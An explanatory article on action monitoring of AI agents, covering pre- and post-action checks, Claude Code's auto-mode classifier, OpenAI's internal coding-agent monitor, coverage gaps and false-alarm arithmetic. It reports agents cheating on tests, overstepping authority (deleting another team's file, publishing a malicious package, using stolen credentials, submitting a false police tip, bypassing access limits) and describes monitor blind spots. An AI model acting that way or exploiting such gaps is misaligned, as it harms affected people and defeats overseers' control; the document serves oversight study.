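# Monitoring and stopping risky actions by AI agents: how it works and whether it can serve as a safety standard

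## What it means to limit an AI agent's actions by monitoring

Action monitoring is a safety measure in which a second system examines an AI agent's actions, while the agent works or soon afterwards, and flags or blocks those that look harmful. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools, such as running commands, editing files, filling in web forms and sending messages. Companies use agents to write software, run parts of financial services and speed up AI research, often with nobody watching them work.

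Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a study for the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. They describe monitors that block an action before it does harm as a core approach to this problem. Monitors are now the main form of oversight for the agents that developers use internally, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026).

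### Agents, actions, transcripts and monitors

A language model produces only text. It becomes an agent when a program around it, called the harness, carries out requests in that text. For example, the model may write a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. A long task can take hundreds of these rounds.

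An action is a step the agent takes that affects something outside itself, such as running a command, changing a file or making a web request. The reasoning text a model writes before it acts, also called its chain of thought, is not an action because it changes nothing outside the model, though it often helps to explain one.

The transcript records the whole session's instructions, reasoning text, actions and results. AISI, whose researchers call this record a trajectory, ran an automated monitor over trajectories to count how often models cheated in its tests. The monitor labelled whole trajectories as well as single actions. Both levels are useful because a deletion that looks routine on its own can look alarming beside the request that led to it, and a session can go badly wrong through steps that are each unremarkable.

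A monitor is any system that examines an agent's actions and flags or blocks the risky ones. It can be a simple list of forbidden commands, but more commonly now it is another language model that reads the agent's actions, its reasoning text or both. Language-model monitors make mistakes. AISI revised its cheating monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it against examples that people had found by hand, but it still treats the monitor's counts of cheating as lower bounds. Agents also differ in how easy they are to monitor. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which someone can tell, from actions, outputs and other evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

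### The loop, step by step

Suppose a company's server has run out of disk space, and an employee tells an agent to "free up some space". The agent lists the largest folders. One of them, db_old, takes up 40 gigabytes and has not changed in eleven months. The agent describes the folder as stale in its reasoning text and asks to run a command that would delete it and everything inside. Nothing in the transcript shows whether db_old holds the only backup of the customer database.

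At this point the command is still text. If the company checks actions before they run, the harness holds the command and sends it to the monitor with the employee's request, the recent transcript and a policy the company has written, either in plain prose or as a list of rules. The policy might forbid an agent from deleting data it did not create unless the user has named that data.

The monitor compares the command with the policy and returns one of three verdicts: allow, block or flag. If the command is allowed, the harness runs it and the session continues. If it is blocked, the harness refuses to run it and ideally gives a reason, so that the agent can make a better request, such as clearing the package cache or asking the employee about db_old. If it is flagged, a person receives an alert, and the command either waits for that person or runs in the meantime, depending on how the company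 has set up the system.

The reviewer who opens the alert sees the command, the monitor's reason and the surrounding transcript. Unlike the monitor, she can also call the database team and ask whether the folder was junk or the backup. The alert is useful only if someone then acts on the answer. If the folder was junk, she approves the deletion and perhaps amends the policy to prevent repeat alerts. If it was the backup, the response may include ending the session, checking what else the agent deleted and revoking its write access to that disk.

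Some monitors read the transcript only after the action has run. The loop has the same parts, but the folder is already gone, and monitoring can only shorten the time until someone notices.

Large developers divide the judging among several monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers for the company's internal traffic. The first layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical state instead of its text. The next three are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by human response. The layers are presumably ordered by the resources they require, since a probe can run on nearly everything but an investigator can't review that much.

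### What the verdict turns on

The risk of deleting a folder depends on what it contains. If a folder named db_old holds software packages that anyone can download again, deleting it would at worst slow down work for an afternoon, and a monitor that stopped the command would be a nuisance. If the folder holds the customer database, the same command could cripple the company.

Whether to pause an action depends on how easily the loss could be reversed, as well as how bad it would be. If the server keeps nightly snapshots, an administrator can restore the db_old folder in ten minutes, whatever was in it. If the agent proposes to move the folder to another disk, the mistake is even easier to undo. A plain delete command on a disk without snapshots leaves nothing to restore from, so even a modest loss may deserve a pause.

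Some severity scales merge the two considerations. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a public collection of complaints about AI agents, grades harm from "no real damage" through recoverable loss and real cost to recover, up to irreversible or critical harm. Of its 3,607 reports, 622 concern destructive actions. Of all the reports, 121 fall in the top grade and 2,841, almost four in five, fall in the bottom two. These proportions are rough, because the reports are unverified user accounts and a language model sorted them. Taken at face value, they suggest that a policy should interrupt only a small minority of actions.

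The decision also depends on what the user authorised. "Free up some space" does not authorise the agent to destroy a backup, but "Delete db_old, there is a copy on the archive server" does, and the command should pass. A bare "delete db_old" is harder to judge because the user named the folder but may have forgotten what it holds. Reasonable policies could differ on whether to ask for confirmation, but asking takes only a few seconds, which is a strong argument for doing so when the data may be irreplaceable.

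A user's permission also covers only what belongs to that user. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test by the security company Gray Swan that closely resembles the invented case. The task was to free space in a shared build cache, a store of files that several teams reuse when they compile software. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Whoever assigned the task had no authority to let the agent delete the other team's file.

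Based on the facts first given, the monitor should block the deletion of db_old or hold it for a person to review. The loss could be serious, the command leaves no copy, and the employee never mentioned the folder. This is true even if the folder turns out to be junk, because the monitor's decision has to be based on what the transcript shows. A usable policy therefore needs a rule for cases where the transcript leaves the right decision unclear.

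### An early version

Engineers monitored running software long before AI agents existed. According to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), software developers were converging by 2008 on DevOps, a set of practices that built quality checks into the whole life of a program. Those checks mostly test whether a service is up and returns the right results. Judging whether the user wanted an agent to make a particular deletion requires something that can read the request, and language models made that practical.

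Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues (2023) built an early monitor of this kind in *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild*. They wanted to test agents on the open internet without a person watching each step, and their main concern was irreversible harm. They assumed a worst case in which the agent runs directly on a user's machine, possibly with full administrator rights and unrestricted network access. Harm in that setting has to pass through the web or the file system, so their monitor intercepted web and file actions just before the harness carried them out and ignored everything else.

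The monitor was a language model, GPT-3.5, which scored each action from 0 to 100 for safety. Its instructions were to score doubtful cases between 50 and 75. An action that involved a file or web address outside an approved list automatically scored 0. Any score below a threshold stopped the run, and the researchers found by trial that a threshold of 68 worked best.

The researchers collected 1,965 outputs from AutoGPT, an early open-source agent, working on 29 kinds of task. Because a random sample of 100 contained only one off-task output and no unsafe ones, they wrote 57 bad outputs by hand, 30 unsafe and 27 off-task, and used these to replace 30% of the originals. On data held back for evaluation, the monitor caught 98.3% of the bad outputs, and 82.1% of its alarms were correct.

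Both numbers make the monitor look better than it is. Fifty-seven examples fill 30% of 1,965 places, so each appears about ten times, and the researchers almost certainly tuned and tested the monitor on many of the same texts. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common bad outputs are. The published figures imply that the monitor flagged about 9% of harmless outputs. If only one output in a hundred were bad, as in the sample the researchers inspected, the monitor would raise roughly nine false alarms for every true one.

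When Naihin and colleagues removed the agent's previous response from the monitor's input, the share of correct alarms fell from 82.1% to 77.4%, and overall performance dropped more than when they removed any other single component. This side result bears on db_old because a command is hard to judge without the steps that led up to it.

### How monitoring differs from other safeguards

Training is meant to change the agent itself, so that it asks about db_old before proposing to delete anything. If training always succeeded, the monitor would have nothing to catch. Monitoring is designed for the cases where training fails, and it leaves the agent unchanged.

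Permissions and isolated environments make an action impossible, whatever the agent proposes. An operator can give the agent read-only access to the disk, or let it work on a copy of the server (a sandbox). No one then has to judge whether a deletion is safe, which is a great advantage. But an agent that cannot write to the disk cannot free space on it either, and agents are useful largely because they are allowed to change things. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that containing agents requires being able to see what they do. It says that AI companies hurried to lock agents down after several broke out of tests in the summer of 2026, while the ability to detect a loss of control lagged behind.

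Writers differ on whether monitoring includes blocking. monika_j and Hobbhahn count blocking as a form of containment, along with sandboxes, and use "monitoring" only for noticing that something has gone wrong. Taylor and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include monitors that block. The broader sense is more convenient here because the same judgement about db_old can lead to either a block or an alert.

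Tests before release take place in situations that the testers have invented. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how the institute put OpenAI's model through simulated cybersecurity exercises before its public release. The testers switched off the classifiers that normally block unauthorised attacks to see what the model would attempt without them. It carried out such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A developer can use a result like this to judge how much monitoring a model needs, but testing before release cannot stop the model from deleting something on a particular server months later.

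Legal texts also use "monitoring" to mean an authority's oversight of companies or a market. A regulator may read a company's incident reports, but it does not follow the commands of the company's AI agents in real time.

Even within the companies that deploy AI, "monitoring" covers many activities. Rao and colleagues define it as any measurement of an AI system once it is at least partly in operation. They derived six kinds of monitoring from three workshops and 87 papers, and the table applies them to the disk-space agent.

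| Kind of monitoring | What it measures | A question about the disk-space agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Does it free space without destroying anything of value? |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | How often is the agent unavailable? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including quality and transparency | Can the employee tell what it deleted? |
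| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Could text planted in a file steer it into deleting data? |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Did the company have a legal duty to keep those records? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects, including on human flourishing | What becomes of the work of system administrators? |

Action monitoring has no row of its own. Functionality is the nearest fit, since an agent that deletes the only backup is not working as intended. Security could also fit, because Rao and colleagues include under it workshop participants' questions about whether a model is scheming or trying to subvert its monitoring. Checking an action against a written policy also resembles compliance. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap. A greater difficulty is that all six describe measurement, whereas a monitor that blocks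 a command also intervenes. The scheme lists what an organisation might observe, and, as the workshop participants complained, no trusted standards exist for most of it.

### Why developers want a second line of defence

Monitoring is needed because training does not reliably prevent risky actions. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched at the start of December 2026, shows how much the results of training vary between models. For 20 models, the company measured the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

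Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected, as in the build-cache case. The margins of error are wide. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Neither the margins of error nor that commercial interest could explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. A company that replaces one agent with another may change the rate of misconduct many times over without knowing it. Even if the best rate, 0.8%, carried over to daily use, which Gray Swan's scenarios cannot establish, a firm running 10,000 sessions a day would have about 80 with cheating for a monitor to catch.

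Telling an agent not to misbehave makes misbehaviour less common but doesn't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The rate of cheating was 33.0% with no warning and 8.5% under the strictest wording, which listed the forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. Four models cheated more after being warned, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's own infrastructure. An employee who adds "and don't delete anything important" to the request therefore makes the agent less likely to delete db_old, but can't be sure that it won't.

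Some evidence suggests that a monitor would catch risky actions that other safeguards miss. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both overreached and deceived, and five in which it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. The agent did not effectively disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its transcript in any of these cases, and the collection concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all if anyone had applied it. However, the collection could include only incidents that somebody had found, so it would miss an agent that had hidden its traces well.

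## Checking before an action or reviewing it afterwards

A check before the action can save the db_old folder, because the harness waits for the monitor's approval. A review afterwards may come minutes or months later. It can only help the company restore the folder (if a copy exists), stop the agent from deleting anything else, and write a better policy.

Reviewing actions afterwards has some advantages. A reviewer can see what the command returned and what the agent did next, while a check beforehand must be made within seconds, using only what the session has produced so far. A company can also go back over old transcripts when it learns of a new kind of failure.

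### How far an agent gets before anyone looks

Suppose an agent takes six actions a minute in a two-hour session. Its first action is harmful, and a monitor reviews the transcript up to 30 minutes after the session ends. The detection delay, the time between the harmful action and its discovery, can then reach two and a half hours, and the agent can take about 720 more actions before the review. If the first action copied a password, the agent could use it in any later action.

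A faster review would not prevent any of those 720 actions, because the agent takes all of them before the review begins. Starting the review during the session would help. A monitor that reads the transcript 30 minutes behind the agent would raise the alarm after about 180 actions, and one a minute behind would raise it after six. Even a one-minute delay is too long if the agent's second action sends the password to a stranger.

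The half-hour lag is realistic. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) modelled a typical AI developer from public documents and questioned whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough given how fast agents act. In those documents, both Anthropic and OpenAI described reviewing their agents' sessions after they had ended.

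### Stop orders that come too late

Carlucci and colleagues looked for ways that oversight can fail even when each part works. One of their methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, comes from safety engineering and treats an organisation as a set of controllers that give orders and receive feedback. The analyst examines how each order could lead to harm, including when it is correct but comes too late. One unsafe order they identified is a safety team's order to shut down an AI agent after it has already done the damage.

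They give two explanations for such delays. The warning may sit in a queue before it reaches the safety team, or the team may see at once that it must stop the agent but have to wait for slow approval. Nothing has broken in either case, so a company that tested its monitor and its shutdown command separately would find no fault. In the example above, the agent could take another 120 actions while an engineer spends 20 minutes getting a manager's permission.

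Delay can also weaken the review of code that agents write. Human reviewers may merge the code into the company's codebase before they see the monitor's risk score. One remedy would be to hold the merge until the monitor has finished. The monitor would still run after the agent had written the code, but it would run before the merge, which is the more important action to check.

The public documents also name someone who can expand an AI system's deployment but nobody who can cut it back, so it is unclear who would give a stop order. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may well have settled this internally. They propose that developers regularly report the time from alert to intervention and give the full figures to an auditor in confidence. They had no operational data, so their study can show how delay could make a sound control fail, but not how often this happens.

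### What each costs

Checking an action before it runs makes the agent wait. If each check took two seconds, 720 checks would add 24 minutes to the two-hour session. The monitor also uses computing power, and every false alarm interrupts legitimate work.

Developers can reduce the computing power needed for checks by running them in stages. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this with its "constitutional classifiers", which screen a model's outputs for policy violations. Thoroughly screening all traffic increased the computing power needed by 23%. Anthropic cut this increase to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and thoroughly analyzing only the small share it flagged. These classifiers judge text instead of agents' actions, but checking in stages works for both.

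Reviewing actions afterwards does not delay the agent, but it requires the company to keep records. Srikumar and Nguyen, using the example of a bank whose agents take on new clients, argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool use would be impractically expensive, and that several companies hold the data and do not share it. They recommend recording less detail and monitoring high-stakes uses more heavily. However, reviewers cannot examine steps that were not logged. The company also has to pay for any damage the agent did before the review.

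### Which actions need a check first

Actions that are irreversible or severe need a check before they run, and review afterwards is usually enough for the rest. Often, an action can be undone only for a limited time. If a server keeps its snapshots for a week, an administrator can restore a deleted folder on the sixth day but not on the eighth. Review is therefore adequate only if the company can find and undo the mistake in time. The table applies this to some common actions.

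| Action | What a later review can still achieve | Sensible timing |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file under version control | Restore the earlier version | Review afterwards |
| Delete a folder when the server keeps snapshots for a week | Restore most of it, if someone notices within the week | Review afterwards, within days |
| Delete the only copy of a folder | Establish what is lost | Check before action |
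| Publish a secret key | Replace the key, though others may have used it already | Check before action |
| Submit a form to an outside organisation | Ask the recipient to disregard it | Check before action |

Severity matters separately from reversibility because some reversible actions do a lot of harm before anyone reverses them. If an agent shuts down a hospital's booking system, an administrator can restart it in ten minutes, but patients suffer in the meantime.

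A rough calculation shows why checking every action is wasteful. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful and the check catches 80% of the harmful ones. If each harmful action does $50,000 of irreparable damage, the check saves an average of $4 per action. If version control can undo all but $50 of the damage, the check saves 0.4 cents. A check that costs one cent per action in computing, waiting and false alarms is therefore worthwhile only in the first case. These numbers are invented, and a company will rarely know how often its agents take harmful actions, but the two savings are so far apart that the conclusion would hold even with large errors in the estimates.

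### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or modified files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Auto mode, which gives most of these decisions to a monitor, became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

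Auto mode sorts actions roughly by how much damage they could do. Tools that only read or search files run without a check. So do edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and undo them through version control. A classifier, which is itself a language model, must approve shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project before they run, unless the user has set a narrow rule that allows them.

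The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material and reasons step by step before it decides. Both stages use the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. It left out the results because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker.

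Anthropic found that including this material made the classifier worse at spotting actions that went beyond the user's wishes. By contrast, the 2023 monitor built by Naihin and colleagues did worse without the agent's previous response. The two systems differ too much to show which approach is better in general. In the disk-space case, auto mode's classifier would receive "free up some space" and the command to delete db_old, but not the fact that the folder had been unchanged for eleven months. It should still block the command, because its instructions treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

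Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter alone and for both stages together. An action is "overeager" if the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

| Test set | What the rate measures | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
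| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the check tolerable to work with. At these rates, a harmless session of 720 actions would have about 61 mistaken blocks with the fast filter alone and about three with both stages. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode stops and consults the user. With the fast filter alone, the agent would reach the 20-block limit after about 40 minutes of harmless work. However, the second stage also lets through more harmful actions.

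The 17% figure represents about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out any overeager action that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it treated "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history.

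Later tests gave both better and much worse results. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a controlled study, while 1,053 paid testers who approved commands by hand caught 13.6%. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks and helped Anthropic strengthen it, which cut the miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had seen some of the attacks while making the changes, which explains part of the improvement. On a separate set that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed.

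besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside stress test of Claude Code in 128 constructed scenarios, which varied, among other things, how much an action could affect and how risky the environment was. Auto mode stopped 27 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 22 of 111 acceptable actions.

The published counts imply that 51 of the 115 misses never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets those kinds of action through without a check. Version control may make an unauthorised edit easy to undo, but someone still has to notice it. The classifier checked the other 64 and allowed them, which was 70% of the harmful actions that reached it. Both this figure and Anthropic's 17% can be right, since the testers designed their scenarios and Anthropic collected its cases from real sessions. But a company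 cannot assume that the 17% will hold for its own work.

Even an imperfect check can prevent a lot of damage. Anthropic describes an internal session in which Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand containers and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. But the company still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

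### Harm that came to light late

Some harmful actions take effect too quickly for a later review to contain. Fortune (2026) reported that during one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry after reasoning that the exercise was a simulation. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude then obtained and used that company's login details. Withdrawing the package would stop new installations but would not clean the systems that already had it.

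In a slightly longer incident at Meta in March 2026, an internal AI agent exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it, Srikumar and Nguyen report. That would be quick for a review that starts only after a long session ends, but closing off access does not recover data that someone has already copied.

Other actions stay hidden for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth, from January, was in a batch of transcripts that the search missed. The company came across that batch in August while gathering material for the independent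 evaluator METR.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected the 9.2 million, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Checks before action could not have provided this assurance about past activity, but the review came about seven months too late for the owners of the system that Claude entered in January.

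The company has also added a check for this type of failure that runs before the model acts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

That classifier would not help when a test is supposed to use the internet. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed further actions on real websites and servers, some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and worked around restrictions on data and web access. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier security incidents and found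 they had "minimal real-world impact".

The best-known case took place on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in a form there indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police first heard about this from Anthropic on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The delay of more than two months includes both the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it took to report it.

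The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached the police. Anthropic had no control over that filter. If the tip had looked more credible, detectives could have spent weeks on it before the company told them it was false. To stop the tip beforehand, a checker would have had to recognise that an example task should not use a form on a murder inquiry's website. A language model that reads the task and the page together could make that judgement fairly easily.

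Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that the cutoff applies to all of these evaluations until the company can guarantee control of its agents. Without a connection, no monitor has to judge whether a particular form is safe to submit. Anthropic presumably now has to use copies of websites to test how Claude behaves on the web, and these tests may not show everything Claude would do on real sites.

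## Coverage, missed actions and false alarms

In the outside stress test of auto mode, more than a third of the unauthorised actions never reached the classifier, so the classifier's error rate alone does not show how many went ahead. Coverage, the share of an organisation's agent activity that any monitor checks, should therefore be measured separately. A monitor's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it fails to flag, counting only the actions it checks, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions or sessions it flags.

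| Rate | Formula | In the stress test |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Activity that a monitor sees ÷ all agent activity | 91 of 142 unauthorised actions, or 64% |
| Miss rate | Harmful actions seen but not flagged ÷ harmful actions seen | 64 of 91, or 70% |
| False-alarm rate | Harmless actions flagged ÷ harmless actions seen | 22 of 111, or 20%, if the classifier saw them all |

Auto mode checked 64% of the unauthorised actions and stopped 30% of those, which is 19% of the total. Even a perfect classifier could not have stopped more than 64%.

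A false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per action or per session. Anthropic's rate of 0.4% for auto mode is a share of actions. If the errors fell at random, about 94% of harmless sessions with 720 actions would contain at least one. Real errors probably cluster in fewer sessions, but two companies could still publish very different false-alarm rates for the same monitor if one counted actions and the other counted sessions.

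### From a harmful action to a response

A flag raised after the action achieves nothing until someone acts on it. Where people handle the alerts, the share of harmful actions that monitoring catches is the product of four shares:

share caught = coverage × (1 − miss rate) × share of true flags that reach a reviewer × share of those that the reviewer escalates

A flag is true if it points to real harm. Escalating it means passing it to someone who can stop the agent or repair the damage. Each share is measured only among the cases that got through the previous step.

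The figures in the next table are invented. A company's agents run 10 million sessions in a month, 10 of which are harmful. Coverage is 99.9%, the miss rate is 10% and the false-alarm rate is 0.1%. Reviewers see every flag and escalate 80% of the correct ones.

| Step | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 9,999,990 |
| A monitor sees the session | 9.99 | about 9,990,000 |
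| The monitor flags it | 8.99 | about 9,990 |
| The flag reaches a reviewer | 8.99 | about 9,990 |
| The reviewer escalates it | 7.19 | depends on the reviewers |

Monitoring catches about 7 of the 10 harmful sessions. Reviewers have to find 9 true flags among roughly 10,000 false ones. The monitor wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless sessions, but harmless sessions are so much more common than harmful ones that 99.9% of its flags are false.

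At five minutes per flag, review would take more than 800 hours, enough to occupy five people full-time for the month. An 80% escalation rate may be optimistic for reviewers who see so few real cases. Anthropic found that some of its own reviewers had wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

The formula also shows which improvement would help most. Halving the miss rate to 5% would raise the number caught from 7.2 to 7.6. Having reviewers escalate 90% of the true flags instead of 80% would raise it from 7.2 to 8.1. Extending coverage to the last 0.1% of sessions would add less than 0.01.

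That last result holds only if harmful sessions are as common in unmonitored activity as in monitored activity. If three of the ten harmful sessions took place in the unmonitored 0.1%, the company would catch five instead of seven, and monitoring that 0.1% would become the most valuable improvement. The formula should use the share of *harmful* activity that is monitored, but companies can measure only the share of all activity, and the two may differ widely.

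### Where to set the threshold

Many monitors give each session a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also raises more false alarms. The next table, which also uses invented numbers, applies three thresholds to the same 10 million sessions. Its last column assumes that reviewers can read 10,000 flags, pick them at random if there are more, and escalate 80% of the true flags they read.

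| Threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Harmful sessions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 1% | 9.8 | about 99,900 | 0.8 |
| Middle | 10% | 0.1% | 9.0 | about 9,990 | 7.2 |
| High | 40% | 0.01% | 6.0 | about 1,000 | 4.8 |

The low threshold has the lowest miss rate but catches the least harm, because reviewers never read nine in ten of its flags. They could avoid this by starting with the highest scores, but they would then read almost exactly the flags that the middle threshold produces and again catch about seven harmful actions. So the number of flags that people can read determines the effective threshold, whatever threshold the engineers choose.

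Ten thousand false alarms can be worth reviewing. If each review costs $5 and each harmful session that reviewers catch would have done $50,000 of damage, the middle threshold costs about $50,000 in reviews and prevents about $360,000 of damage. If the company then hired enough reviewers for the low threshold, they would read 90,000 more flags, at a cost of about $450,000, to catch 0.6 more harmful sessions. The extra reviews would be worth the money only if a harmful session did more than about $700,000 of damage. A company might reasonably choose a low threshold for agents that can reach customer records and a high one for agents that tidy documentation.

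A second automated stage can also filter the flags before people see them. If it discarded 99% of the false flags and 10% of the true ones, reviewers would receive about 100 false flags and 8 true ones. At the same escalation rate, they would catch 6.5 harmful sessions instead of 7.2, but they could spend more than seven hours on each flag instead of five minutes. The extra time would probably improve their decisions, which might more than make up for the loss. But no one would see the true flags that the second stage discarded, and a company that measured only the first stage would not know about them.

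### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI published an account of how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. Tarre (2026) explains in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that such agents are a sensitive case because they can reach some company systems, read the code and documents behind the company's safeguards, and in some cases try to change them.

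At that time, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, a language model that reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end. In standard deployments it had access to everything in the session, including the messages, the agent's reasoning text, its tool calls and their results. It gave suspicious sessions a category and a severity level and alerted the teams responsible. People saw only these flagged sessions, a limit that OpenAI presented as a way to protect employees' privacy. The company hoped to shorten the review delay and eventually check actions before they ran.

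OpenAI said less than 0.1% of traffic fell outside the monitor's coverage, mostly in custom-built or local setups. In five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, which OpenAI's safety oversight and security teams reviewed. Many came from employees deliberately testing the system, so the number of genuine problems was smaller. Real use triggered no alerts at the highest level, which is for rare and serious misconduct such as coherent scheming against the company.

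A thousand moderate alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for people to read carefully. That is fewer than one per 10,000 sessions, less than a tenth of the 0.1% in the worked example, although the count excludes any lower-severity alerts.

The absence of top-severity alerts is harder to interpret. If serious cases occur independently and the monitor catches them all, a count of zero rules out, at 95% confidence, an underlying rate of more than about three cases in five months. If the monitor misses half, the limit rises to six, and if it misses nine in ten, to 30. In general the limit is 3 ÷ (1 − miss rate), so a count of zero is weak evidence without a miss rate for that kind of misconduct.

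OpenAI acknowledged, Tarre reports, that it cannot yet confidently measure the share of misconduct its monitor misses in open-ended real use, and that doing so would take more targeted tests. Misses are hard to measure because they are so rare among the sessions the monitor does not flag. In the worked example, about one harmful session remains among almost ten million that the monitor checked and did not flag. Someone reading these in random order would get through about five million, on average, before finding it. False alarms are much easier to measure because almost all real sessions are harmless, so a company can run its monitor on a sample of a few thousand.

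As further evidence, OpenAI said the monitor flagged every session that employees had separately reported, and some that nobody had reported. The monitor also had a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI noted that this test is easier for the monitor than real use in several respects.

Whatever its miss rate, the monitor was clearly useful, because it showed that OpenAI's models were too willing to work around restrictions to finish a task, especially when the wording of a request encouraged it. OpenAI rewrote one set of instructions that had this effect, and similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. OpenAI found no sign that the models had aims beyond the task. This finding rests on sessions that the monitor flagged or employees reported, so it does not rule out an agent that hid its aims from both.

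### How much of the activity a monitor sees

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a later three-week exercise by two outside groups, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research. The exercise was partly meant to estimate what share of agent activity OpenAI was monitoring up to 21 July 2026.

The share of traffic eligible for monitoring depended on the kind of activity. METR estimated that 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible (Cross, 2026, *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*). For agents that used OpenAI's stronger models through the Responses API, a general interface for software that calls a model, METR estimated roughly 75% to 94% and warned that the true figure could lie outside that range.

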